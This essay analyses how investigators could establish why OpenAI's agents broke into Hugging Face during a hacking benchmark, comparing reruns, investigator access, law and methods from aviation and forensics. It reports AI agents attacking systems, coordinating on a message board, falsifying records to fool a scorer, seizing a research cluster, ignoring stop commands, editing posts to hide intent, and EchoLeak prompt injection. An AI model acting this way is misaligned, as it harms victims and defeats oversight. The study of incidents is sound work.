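A more informative experiment could focus on the decision to join. Investigators have a copy of the message board and know roughly when each message appeared. They could give a single agent an ExploitGym task, a simulated internet with a fake Hugging Face, and the board as it stood at 08:00 on 11 July, just before the busiest hour for joining. They would then change one thing about the agent's situation and count how often it tried to break in. The four main readings predict different results.

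| Change for this agent | It wants a working exploit | It wants to fool the scorer | It is helping or obeying others | It is collecting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own flag is enough to pass, and nothing reads its transcript | Attacks nearly stop | Attacks nearly stop | Little change | Little change |
| It gets the scorer's code, which includes a real transcript check | Little change | Attacks fall | Little change | Little change |
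| Its own task is easy to solve as intended | Attacks nearly stop | Attacks fall, except if it is "poisoned" | Little change | Little change |
| There is no message board | It still tries alone | It still tries alone | Attacks nearly stop | It still tries alone |
| It has passed, but can keep running | Attacks stop | Attacks stop | Little change | Little change |

The first change wouldn't settle the dispute between OpenAI's July statement and the findings of Wijk and colleagues, although it seems the obvious one because the agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer. An agent that wanted a working exploit only in order to pass would also stop once its flag was enough to pass. The change would still be useful because it would show whether the agent cared about its own result.

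Giving agents the scorer's code would separate the two motives better. An agent looking for information about the scorer would no longer need to break in, while one looking for an exploit would have as much reason to do so as before. An agent that hoped to tamper with the scorer directly might also still attack. Easy tasks would help too if investigators compared "poisoned" agents with the rest, since a poisoned agent that wanted to fool the scorer would still have a reason to attack.

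The results of removing the board are harder to interpret because the board gave agents stolen credentials and a working method as well as contact with other agents. Attacks could fall because agents no longer knew how to carry them out. A better test would keep the technical information and delete the orders, the requests and the talk of a collective. Investigators should also count failed attempts, since a lone agent might try just as often but fail more.

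The motives of helping others and collecting access predict the same behavior in every row except the one without a board. If an agent had passed and had no board but still kept extending its access, that would be strong evidence that it valued access for its own sake.

Most agents seem to have had several reasons, so removing one might change little, and investigators might wrongly conclude that it hadn't mattered. As with Kimi's emails, they would need to make the changes together as well as one at a time.

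Investigators need more runs to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 40%, they would need about 390 runs of each version. For a fall from 50% to 5%, they would need about 20 of each.

Testing OpenAI's explanation that training caused the behavior requires a different comparison. The probing that increased during training occurred when agents' proper tools were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI kept versions of HPIM from different stages of training, it could give each the same impossible task. If training was responsible, later versions should attack more often, and the increase should be smaller when the task is possible and the tools work.

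### Why these reruns may mislead

The first obstacle is that OpenAI had already encrypted and withdrawn HPIM by 29 July, when Fortune reported this and the outside investigators began their first visit. Around the same time, METR was calling for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues could do neither with HPIM. OpenAI could presumably restore the model for a supervised experiment, since encryption does not destroy it.

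GPT-5.6 Sol is the natural substitute, since it took part in the attack and OpenAI calls HPIM "comparable in scale" to it. But the two seem to have behaved differently. If Sol made up 5% of the roughly 700 attackers and HPIM the rest, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents on the board joined the attack (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 HPIM agents (62%). These figures are rough, and the agents may also have differed in their tasks, budgets or arrival times. Even so, a rerun with Sol would mainly show how Sol tends to behave.

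A model may also realise that the rerun is a test. That alone would not spoil the experiment, because the agents in July already knew they were taking a benchmark. But an agent that recognised the fake Hugging Face might attack it more freely because nobody could be hurt, or hold back because it thought someone was watching. Newer models might also have read about the real attack during training.

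Suspecting a test affects how models read a situation. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini wondered in 33% of its non-compliant runs whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The figure was 89% in the few non-compliant runs where it had been told in advance to comply. Suspicion may have contributed to some of the resistance. Kimi warned investors about as often when it had written that it might be in a test as when it had not. This is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

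Running one agent against a saved copy of the board would also miss any behaviour that arose from agents responding to one another. To study that, investigators would have to recreate the swarm, which would be expensive, since analysing the July transcripts alone used about $400,000 in computing credits. They would also have to do this several times, because a thousand agents reading the same messages are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

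Even a perfect rerun measures how agents tend to act and can't settle why one agent acted as it did. Removing the ethical content lowered Kimi's warnings from 65 in 100 runs to 35, so at least 30 of every 65 warnings depended on that content, but the rates don't show which ones. Similarly, a rerun might establish that most copies of HPIM attacked to learn about the scorer, but JAN183411 could still have been an exception. Investigators would need to reread its own transcript to judge that.

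## What different investigators are able to see

Only OpenAI could restore HPIM and run it again. METR and Redwood had transcripts but no working copy of the model. Hugging Face started with its own server logs, and researchers with no connection to OpenAI or Hugging Face have to work from what agents leave behind in public. What each investigator can claim about motive depends on which records they hold and who decides what they may publish.

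| Investigator | Main records | What the records can show about motive | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, training records, the model itself | Immediate aims, underlying motives, and how training produced them | Whether others should trust the account |
| Invited outsider | Transcripts that the developer supplies | Immediate aims, and the reasons agents wrote down | How the tendency arose, and how the model would act elsewhere |
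| Victim | Commands, requests and file access on its own systems | What the intruder looked for and took | Why it wanted those things, and often whose agent it was |
| Public researcher | Traces on public websites and services | What an agent was probably trying to fetch | The agent's instructions, its model and its operator |

### What OpenAI could know

OpenAI has the transcripts, the exact times of the agents' actions and the training records, and it employs the staff who set up the tests. Nearly everything the public knows about how training shaped the agents comes from the company, because nobody else has the evidence.

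OpenAI had nearly all of the evidence, but it may not have read all of it before publishing its first explanation, that the agents wanted solutions. It published that explanation two days after the security alert that led it to the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that the company's understanding was still changing in August, as was their own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's analysis. The outside investigators therefore seem to have improved OpenAI's account, even though they had only part of the evidence.

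OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since senators and regulators are asking whether it was careless. The dispute over solutions and the scorer probably matters little to its liability. Whether the agents were hiding from its staff, or would have done something worse in other circumstances, would matter more. The company has published some evidence against itself, such as the cases in which training rewarded cheating, which makes its account of training more credible. It has released far less about what agents were thinking when they took over its research cluster on 19 July, and no outsider has been able to examine that reasoning.

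### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

METR and Redwood's 29 July agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed. METR had proposed very similar questions in an earlier post, except for the one about ExploitGym, which OpenAI asked to add. That question was likely to direct some attention to the benchmark's designers, but it is fair, and there is strong evidence that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

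The agreement with OpenAI left out much of what METR had wanted. The Decoder reported in July that METR thought such investigations should establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The agreement excluded their origins in training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

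The last of these exclusions is probably the most important for a finding about motive. An underlying motive should help predict what an agent will do elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues could describe what the agents pursued that week, but they could not test how far the agents would go to get it.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator rights over the package server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Nearly all the transcripts it supplied date from 7 July or later.

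This makes some of the agents' reasoning hard to interpret. When the founder of the message board realised that it could leave messages for other agents, it wrote, "Could communicate via cache names! Interesting". OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on the package server since May, and HPIM had trained during that time, so the founder may have been repeating a habit from training. Anyone reading only the founder's transcript would think it had just invented the idea. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models tended to improvise various kinds of message boards, but the investigators could not study the earlier cases themselves.

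The visit to OpenAI's offices was planned for two days but grew to six, as OpenAI twice invited the investigators back with more data. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for what they wanted. They also had to take OpenAI's word on some things, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical step in the incident fell between 26 June and 6 July. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

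METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but accepted the free computing credits. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use them, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in a few days, so this limit greatly affected how much they could find out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim reasoning to thirty passages. According to a statement included at the top of the report as a safeguard, OpenAI removed nothing important without the text acknowledging the removal.

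Some of the redactions the text acknowledges still cause problems for readers. For example, OpenAI removed the sizes of the agents' budgets to protect its intellectual property, but readers need to know how much budget an agent had left to judge how much it gave up by sacrificing its run. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM.

OpenAI commented on three drafts of Wijk and colleagues' report, addressing structure, emphasis and tone as well as accuracy. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August. OpenAI could therefore take their findings into account in its own report, but they had no chance to respond to OpenAI's.

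### Whether the investigation was independent

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They add that they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

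Some critics think a report written on these terms should not be called independent. They point out that OpenAI could have refused to provide more data, stopped supplying credits or declined to invite anyone next time, and still told the public that an independent investigation had taken place. Others object that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argues that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period they could study. Several would prefer a legal right of access, so that investigators would not need the company's goodwill.

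The critics are right about how much power OpenAI had, but it is less clear that the company used it to change the conclusions about motive. The published report contradicts OpenAI's first explanation of the attack. It also shows that many agents knew they were acting outside their task and that some falsified their records. A company determined to protect itself would have had reason to resist these findings.

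Readers can see only the published findings, however. The pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe seems more likely to have affected how strongly they worded their conclusions than to have led them to invent or suppress any. Their counts and quotations are therefore safer to rely on than their summaries, such as the heading that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans".

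The investigators also had some leverage, because they could say publicly what they had been unable to establish. Their first draft, on 1 August, warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back the next day. They then asked for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted. Their second draft included a similar warning, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set of transcripts. The company may have needed time to collect the data, but it also had an obvious reason to want the warnings removed.

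Withdrawing would have left the public with less information. Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's report with METR and Redwood's in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He was disappointed with OpenAI's report, which he thought left most of the important questions unanswered and showed little self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture. He found METR and Redwood's far more revealing, and wrote that the agents' behaviour matched long-standing predictions about AI even more closely than he had thought possible.

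Someone who had expected such behaviour may be too quick to see it in ambiguous passages, so his reaction is weak evidence about what the agents wanted. But his comparison of the reports seems fair with regard to motive. METR and Redwood published much more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI did, so others can check the interpretation and disagree with it.

### What Hugging Face could infer from its own systems

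When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew a lot about what the intruder had done but almost nothing about who was responsible. In its disclosure, it concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. It thought the system might be built on security research software, which was a good guess, since the agents were taking a hacking test.

The disclosure mentioned only two possibilities for the model: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) with no restrictions. Either way, somebody would have been using AI to attack the company. The disclosure did not raise the possibility that a developer's own agents had attacked during a test without anyone telling them to. An investigator guessing at the motive then would probably have considered theft, spying or extortion, the usual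 reasons people break into companies.

Investigators could not have corrected this by studying the intruder's methods. In the later timeline that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face writes that the agent followed "a standard escalation shape" once it was inside. Intruders with quite different goals take similar steps, because almost all of them need to find out where they are and gain more access.

The choice of files was much more informative. Hugging Face reports that the intruder accessed only five customer datasets, and that their names and contents suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. A thief looking for trade secrets would have had little reason to pick those five. Even without any written reasoning, this choice makes a motive connected with the test far more likely than ordinary crime. It is much less useful for telling whether the intruder wanted the solutions or the scorer,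 since we would expect the same choice in either case.

By the end of July, Hugging Face had better evidence, because it could match its own logs with those it had recovered from the Modal sandbox. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The earliest action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, about two days before the break-in, so the reconstruction covers some of the preparation as well as the attack.

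Even so, Hugging Face presented its explanation as an inference, writing that "as far as we were able to infer", the agent had come to think that the site might host solutions. This caution was appropriate, because a list of commands does not show what an agent believed. OpenAI had published the same explanation six days earlier and had contributed to the timeline. The timeline is therefore not independent evidence that the agents wanted solutions, and it isn't clear how much Hugging Face would have concluded on its own.

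Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do, with some caution. Hugging Face was in a good position to judge the first point, since it could check its systems for damage. The caution is harder to interpret, because an intruder may move carefully to avoid doing harm or to avoid being noticed. The agents on the message board also had conventions for holding back to avoid disrupting one another's work, and Hugging Face could not have seen these conventions in its server logs.

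Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of filter at OpenAI, which switched it off for them. A victim without the developer's help may have to use a weaker model to interpret the same evidence.

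### Traces on the public internet

HiddenLayer, a security company, found two public repositories that agents had used to pass material out of Hugging Face. It catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510 of them. It describes the intruder's "apparent goal" as getting the solution to the test, and says that sabotage was not the aim. The word "apparent" is sensible because working files show what an agent was building more clearly than why. HiddenLayer may also have taken this explanation of the goal from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had both already given it.

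Researchers have less evidence to work with when the developer publishes nothing about the activity. In late September a team at Asymmetric Security, another security company, spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI agents had been probing Australian government websites and others since March. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) used only public data and found searches for Australian health and prescription statistics, United Nations trade figures and data on American universities.

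From this they concluded that the activity "suggests" the agents' original task was to research public health and other data, "possibly as part of an evaluation". The agents' searches are good evidence of the subject of their task, but much weaker evidence of who set it or whether it was a test, and the word "possibly" reflects that.

Investigators can sometimes infer an agent's immediate aim precisely from public traces. One program the team examined opened a spreadsheet of monthly prescription figures, took 12 values from each matching row and averaged them. The agent was probably trying to calculate an average over a year, perhaps to answer a narrow statistical question. This reading fits a message posted on a public wiki on 21 June, in which an account called ResearchHelperY asked for exact prescription data for local areas in the Australian state of Victoria.

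However, the program fetched the spreadsheet from a version of the institute's website that was still in preparation. As far as Majid and colleagues know, the data itself was already public. Nothing in the program shows whether the agent realised it was somewhere it shouldn't be. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could answer that kind of question because agents wrote about the limits of their task. Here, any equivalent passage would be in a transcript that the researchers do not have.

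Other traces looked more hostile. Agents asked a climate data site for files that could have exposed non-public information, and sent a US Department of Education database a query that might have made it return more records than intended. Majid and colleagues found no evidence that either attempt succeeded. They call the requests to the climate site "attacker reconnaissance tactics", which describes the method without claiming that the agents meant to attack anyone. An agent stuck on a statistics question might send such requests, and so might one looking for secrets. The many ordinary searches for statistics make it more likely that these agents were stuck on a question.

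Public researchers also see an unusual sample of what agents do. Majid and colleagues could follow these agents because the agents had reached other sites through public web services, some of which keep open records. An agent that got its figures in the ordinary way would have left no trace in those records. Some workarounds also left records that somebody later erased or that outsiders cannot read. The traces therefore cannot show how common this behaviour was, and Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

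Transluce is similarly careful when it summarizes its investigations. In October 2026 it described searches through five archives of historical newspapers as "a possible new agent task", and listed the model and its operator as unknown. The searches might have come from a benchmark, from training, or from someone using an agent to research family history, in which case the user's request would be enough to explain them.

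Transluce's headlines can be firmer than its summaries. It titled a report of 30 September *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. "Targeted" could suggest that the agents meant to act against the governments. The summary says the agents "appear to have used aggressive techniques to access public data", which suggests that they wanted the data and the websites were an obstacle to getting it. A reader who saw only the headline could infer the wrong motive.

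In another case, Transluce could identify the models involved. Agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental agency, and to get past checks designed to keep out bots. Transluce did not establish that any agent got past a check. The agents were taking public benchmarks at the time, so researchers had much less need to guess at their task. The task explains why an agent sought EPA data, but not why it tried to get past a check instead of stopping.

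### Cases that depend on the operator

An agent's operator, the person or organisation running it, may have the only record of what it was told to do. On 11 February 2026 a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code change proposed by an agent. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a personal attack on him under its own persona. It ran on OpenClaw, software that people install to run agents on their own computers. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a collection of case files and guides, reports that nobody had reliably identified the operator by June 2026. People also disagreed about how far the agent had acted on its own.

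The harmful act was a public post, but outsiders could not tell whether to look for the agent's motive or a person's. The operator might have told the agent to retaliate, given it a combative character and left it alone, or given it an ordinary coding task and known nothing about the post. The post could look the same in each case. The agent's instructions and session record would probably show which was true, but only the operator was likely to have them.

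Later that month, according to the blog of the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, somebody claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously with an account and the file that set out the agent's persona. Investigators have to be careful with such evidence, because an operator has an obvious interest in claiming that the agent thought of the attack by itself. A persona file could show whether the operator had given the agent a combative character, but not whether anyone had told it to retaliate. A saved session record would be much better evidence if investigators could check that nobody had edited it.

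AI Investigations warns that investigators seldom know at the start of a case whether an agent acted on its own, was someone else's tool or had itself been attacked. Hugging Face was in this position when it announced the break-in on 16 July. It learned whose agents were involved only because OpenAI contacted it four days later. The person who came forward in the Matplotlib case stayed anonymous, which makes their claim much harder to confirm.

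Knowing who the operator is does not always show why an agent acted, either. On 22 February 2026 another OpenClaw agent deleted large numbers of emails from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. She had told it not to take any action, and it ignored her commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the software lost her original instruction when it shortened the agent's history to save space. If so, the agent did not knowingly disobey that instruction, because it no longer had it. But this would not obviously explain why it ignored her later commands to stop.

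According to AI Investigations, the explanation is the operator's reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. Investigators could test it with an exact copy of the agent's context from when it began deleting. There is no standard way to preserve that context, and stopping an agent in an emergency can destroy it.

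## Rules for stating why an agent acted

Most proposed rules for AI incidents cover which records to keep and who should see them. Few cover what investigators may conclude from those records about an agent's reasons, or how they should express doubt. Aviation, forensic science and intelligence analysis have worked on these problems for decades. Some of their methods have done well in experiments, but one of the best known has done rather badly.

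### Proposals from AI governance

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a faulty tool. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed the situation, understood it, made decisions or carried them out. The term "cognitive error" describes flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mental state.

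Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Copilot may have failed to recognize that the instructions were malicious, an error of understanding, or it may have recognized this and followed them anyway, an error of decision-making. The leak looks the same either way, so investigators would need Copilot's written reasoning to tell which error occurred.

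Much of the Hugging Face case fits this scheme. Rewards for cheating during training were a system factor, and the impossible tasks were a contextual one. The agents' false belief about the scorer was an error of understanding. But wanting solutions and wanting to fool the scorer would both count as choosing the wrong goal, an error of decision-making. So investigators could complete the scheme without choosing between OpenAI's July explanation and Wijk and colleagues' August explanation.

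The records and access that Ezell and colleagues ask for would have helped more. They want developers to keep complete, timestamped inputs and outputs, record the exact model version and settings, and give investigators secure access to the model when an incident is severe enough. In the Hugging Face case, exact times might have shown whether the first agents to falsify results had the idea independently, and investigators with access to the model could have done reruns.

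How long developers keep records also matters. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers extend when an investigation needs it. Thirty days can be too short. In July 2026 Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

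Of these proposals, only METR's list of questions directly covers "motives". According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR wants them to run classifiers over training data to see how often similar incidents happened there. In the Hugging Face case, this could have produced an outside finding on how the tendency arose, but the only account now available is OpenAI's.

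However, the list as reported sets no standard for the answers, so an investigator could address every question and still name a primary motive based on labels nobody had checked.

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies pick one important agent workflow and see what they can reconstruct from records alone. Its questions cover the agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts, which records someone could edit, and which would still exist after 90 days. The question about editing affects what investigators can infer about the agent's purpose, although none of the questions is about purpose. In July 2026 an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing on the open internet tried to get malicious code into a public software project. After a human reviewer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless. Anyone who later read only the edited posts could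 easily have misjudged what the agent was trying to do.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring an explanation of why an agent acted. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must give the chain of events, describe the available evidence, and supply a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation".

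A provider could meet that last requirement without mentioning motive, by truthfully writing that impossible tasks, a shared server and persistent training had contributed. If it did mention motive, "to obtain test solutions" would presumably be as acceptable as "to understand the scorer", because the listed items include no standard for choosing between them.

It is also unclear whether the duty would have covered the attack. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, which includes deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious damage to property. OpenAI also never meant to release HPIM. The Commission's powers to demand information or access to a model were due to begin only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), 12 days after OpenAI admitted its part.

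The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. These systems must log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. The rules have no specific requirements for written reasoning, and an internal hacking test is unlikely to count as high-risk.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, requires less. Its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may never see them. The office's first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section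 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Yet a company may need to judge an agent's purpose to know whether it has to report an incident at all. One kind of reportable incident under SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents falsified records during a hacking test, apparently to fool an automated scorer. Whether that counts could depend partly on whom they meant to deceive, and the four items do not cover evidence of that.

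So current law would probably not have changed any finding about motive in this case. Better enforcement would not help much either, because there is no standard for what a finding on motive must contain.

### How air accident investigators separate what from why

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States and can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers and airlines help it gather facts because they know the machinery, but they take no part in the analysis. If they disagree, they can submit their own conclusions. Under international rules, an accident report presents factual information first, then analysis, then conclusions.

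The crash of EgyptAir flight 990 shows how much investigators can establish by following these rules. The Boeing 767 was flying from New York to Cairo on 31 October 1999 when it dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation but asked the NTSB to do it.

The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer (a co-pilot who takes over for part of a long flight) was alone at the controls. The cockpit recorder recorded him saying quietly, in Arabic, "I rely on God". The autopilot disconnected, the engines went to idle and the nose dropped. He repeated the phrase several times. The captain came back, asked what was happening, and told the first officer to pull with him. The two elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, then moved in opposite directions, and someone shut off the engines' fuel.

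American investigators thought the elevators had split because the captain was pulling up while the first officer pushed down. The Egyptian authorities thought that the first officer had not dived the plane on purpose and that a mechanical fault in the elevator controls was more likely. They cited damage in the wreckage of the right elevator's controls and said that Egyptians commonly use the phrase. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since EgyptAir was state-owned and Boeing is American.

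The NTSB tested the mechanical explanation with simulations and trials on a similar aircraft. It concluded that none of the failures it examined matched the recorded flight, and that the pilots could have recovered from them. In its 2002 report, it attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs, but added, "The reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." Egypt continued to reject the finding about the inputs.

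The investigators had the same recordings but still disagreed, even about what the first officer had done. The form of the American report makes it easy to see where they disagree, because a reader can accept that he pushed the nose down without accepting any theory of why. The published transcript also corrected a serious error. Early news reports had quoted him as saying that he had made his decision, but the transcript contains no such line.

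If investigators don't determine why a pilot crashed a plane, they can't easily say whether better medical checks would have prevented the crash. So aviation does not forbid findings on motive. In 2016 French investigators concluded that the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 had crashed it deliberately to kill himself. They had his medical history, and the flight recorder showed that he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the previous flight. They then made recommendations about pilots' mental health.

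If OpenAI had followed the NTSB's pattern, it would have announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, and that it had not determined why. The announcement would have left out a finding that the August investigation contradicted. For Wijk and colleagues, the pattern would mainly have changed OpenAI's part in the drafting. OpenAI could have corrected facts and protected secrets, but it would have had to publish its objections to emphasis and tone under its own name. This would probably have affected Wijk and colleagues' wording more than their conclusions.

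Wider access could have changed what the investigators found. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its technical report. But hired advisers don't have the NTSB's power to demand evidence that a company would rather withhold. The most obvious evidence to demand is the transcripts from 19 July, when agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

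### Keeping the favoured theory from the analyst

Forensic scientists have good evidence that knowing the expected answer affects experts' judgment. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from the case in which the FBI wrongly matched a man's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid bombings. Three examiners now said that their prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide.

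The same thing can happen with DNA. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Of 17 analysts who saw the data without that background, only one agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the data inconclusive.

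Some laboratories therefore give examiners the evidence from the scene first and have them record an opinion before they learn about the suspect. Examiners must document any later change to that opinion. The evidence that background information sways examiners is stronger than the evidence that this remedy makes real casework more accurate.

Blinded reading would be easy with analysis agents, because investigators can start a fresh copy that has seen no earlier conclusions. When Wijk and colleagues asked a second analysis agent about the misleading pull request, it was reviewing the first one's account. A blinded reader would have received only the transcript and a neutral question, such as what the agent under investigation was trying to achieve and whom, if anyone, it expected to mislead. Two separate answers would have been more useful than one answer and a review of it.

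Even a blinded reader could pick up the board's favoured theory from the transcripts. The transcripts are full of agents telling one another that the scorer is what matters, and nobody can remove those messages without removing the evidence.

Forensic science also has rules on wording. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended that examiners report a likelihood ratio rather than say which explanation is true, because judging that also requires evidence they haven't seen. On the network's verbal scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 means "weak support" for one explanation over another.

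Readers can misunderstand those words. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire and colleagues (2013) found that people told of weak support for a claim sometimes became less inclined to believe it. There was less of this confusion when the strength of support was given as a number.

In the Hugging Face case, the rule would have been useful, though it would mostly have changed wording. Anyone who had to write down a ratio for the downloads would have struggled to present them as evidence that the agents wanted solutions.

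### Checking the coding

When investigators sort transcripts by motive, they can have two readers do it independently and report how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reader put 60 of the 100 agents in the scorer group, 30 in the solutions group and 10 elsewhere. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If they agreed on 80 agents, κ would be (0.80 − 0.46)/0.54, or about 0.63. That is well above chance, but leaves 20 agents in dispute, which could be enough to affect the ranking.

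Medical research offers some evidence that a second independent reader reduces errors. *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction in systematic reviews* (Buscemi et al., 2006) found that having one person copy results out of published trials and another check them was faster, but produced about 22% more errors than having two people copy them separately. Identifying a motive is harder than copying a number, so the benefit for incident logs could be larger or smaller.

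Agreement does not show that the readers are right, especially if both are copies of Sol. Investigators also need an error rate from cases with known answers, like the one measured for fingerprint examiners. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) tested 169 examiners on prints whose sources were known to the researchers. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of different people's prints and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of the same person's prints.

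The two kinds of error need separate measurement because they can push a result in different directions. Take only the 90 or so agents that the analysis agent put in the two main groups, two-thirds of them in the scorer group. Let *a* be the chance that it labels a true scorer agent correctly, and *b* the chance that it labels a true solution seeker correctly. If *q* is the share it labels as scorer agents, the true share *s* is

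s = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

If the analysis agent correctly classifies 80% of scorer agents and 80% of solution seekers, the true share of scorer agents is 78%, higher than the 67% it reported. But if it tends to mistake solution seekers for scorer agents, and correctly classifies 95% of scorer agents but only 60% of solution seekers, the true share is 48% and solution seeking is the more common motive. These accuracy figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Of the methods discussed here, this check could most easily have changed the finding.

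Investigators could test the analysis agent on models trained to want a particular thing, as Højmark and colleagues did, because the correct answers would be known. They would put these models in a similar situation, give the transcripts to the agent, and count its mistakes. Comparing the agent's answers with a careful human reading of real transcripts would be easier to arrange, although human readers make mistakes too.

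### Competing explanations and stated confidence

Intelligence analysts often use a table called an analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first idea.

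A small version for the Hugging Face attack might look like this:

| Evidence | Wants a working exploit | Wants to fool the scorer for its own score | Helping or obeying others | Collecting access for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents downloaded private datasets | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Many thought their own task was impossible | Fits badly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Some gave up their own runs to study the scorer | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |
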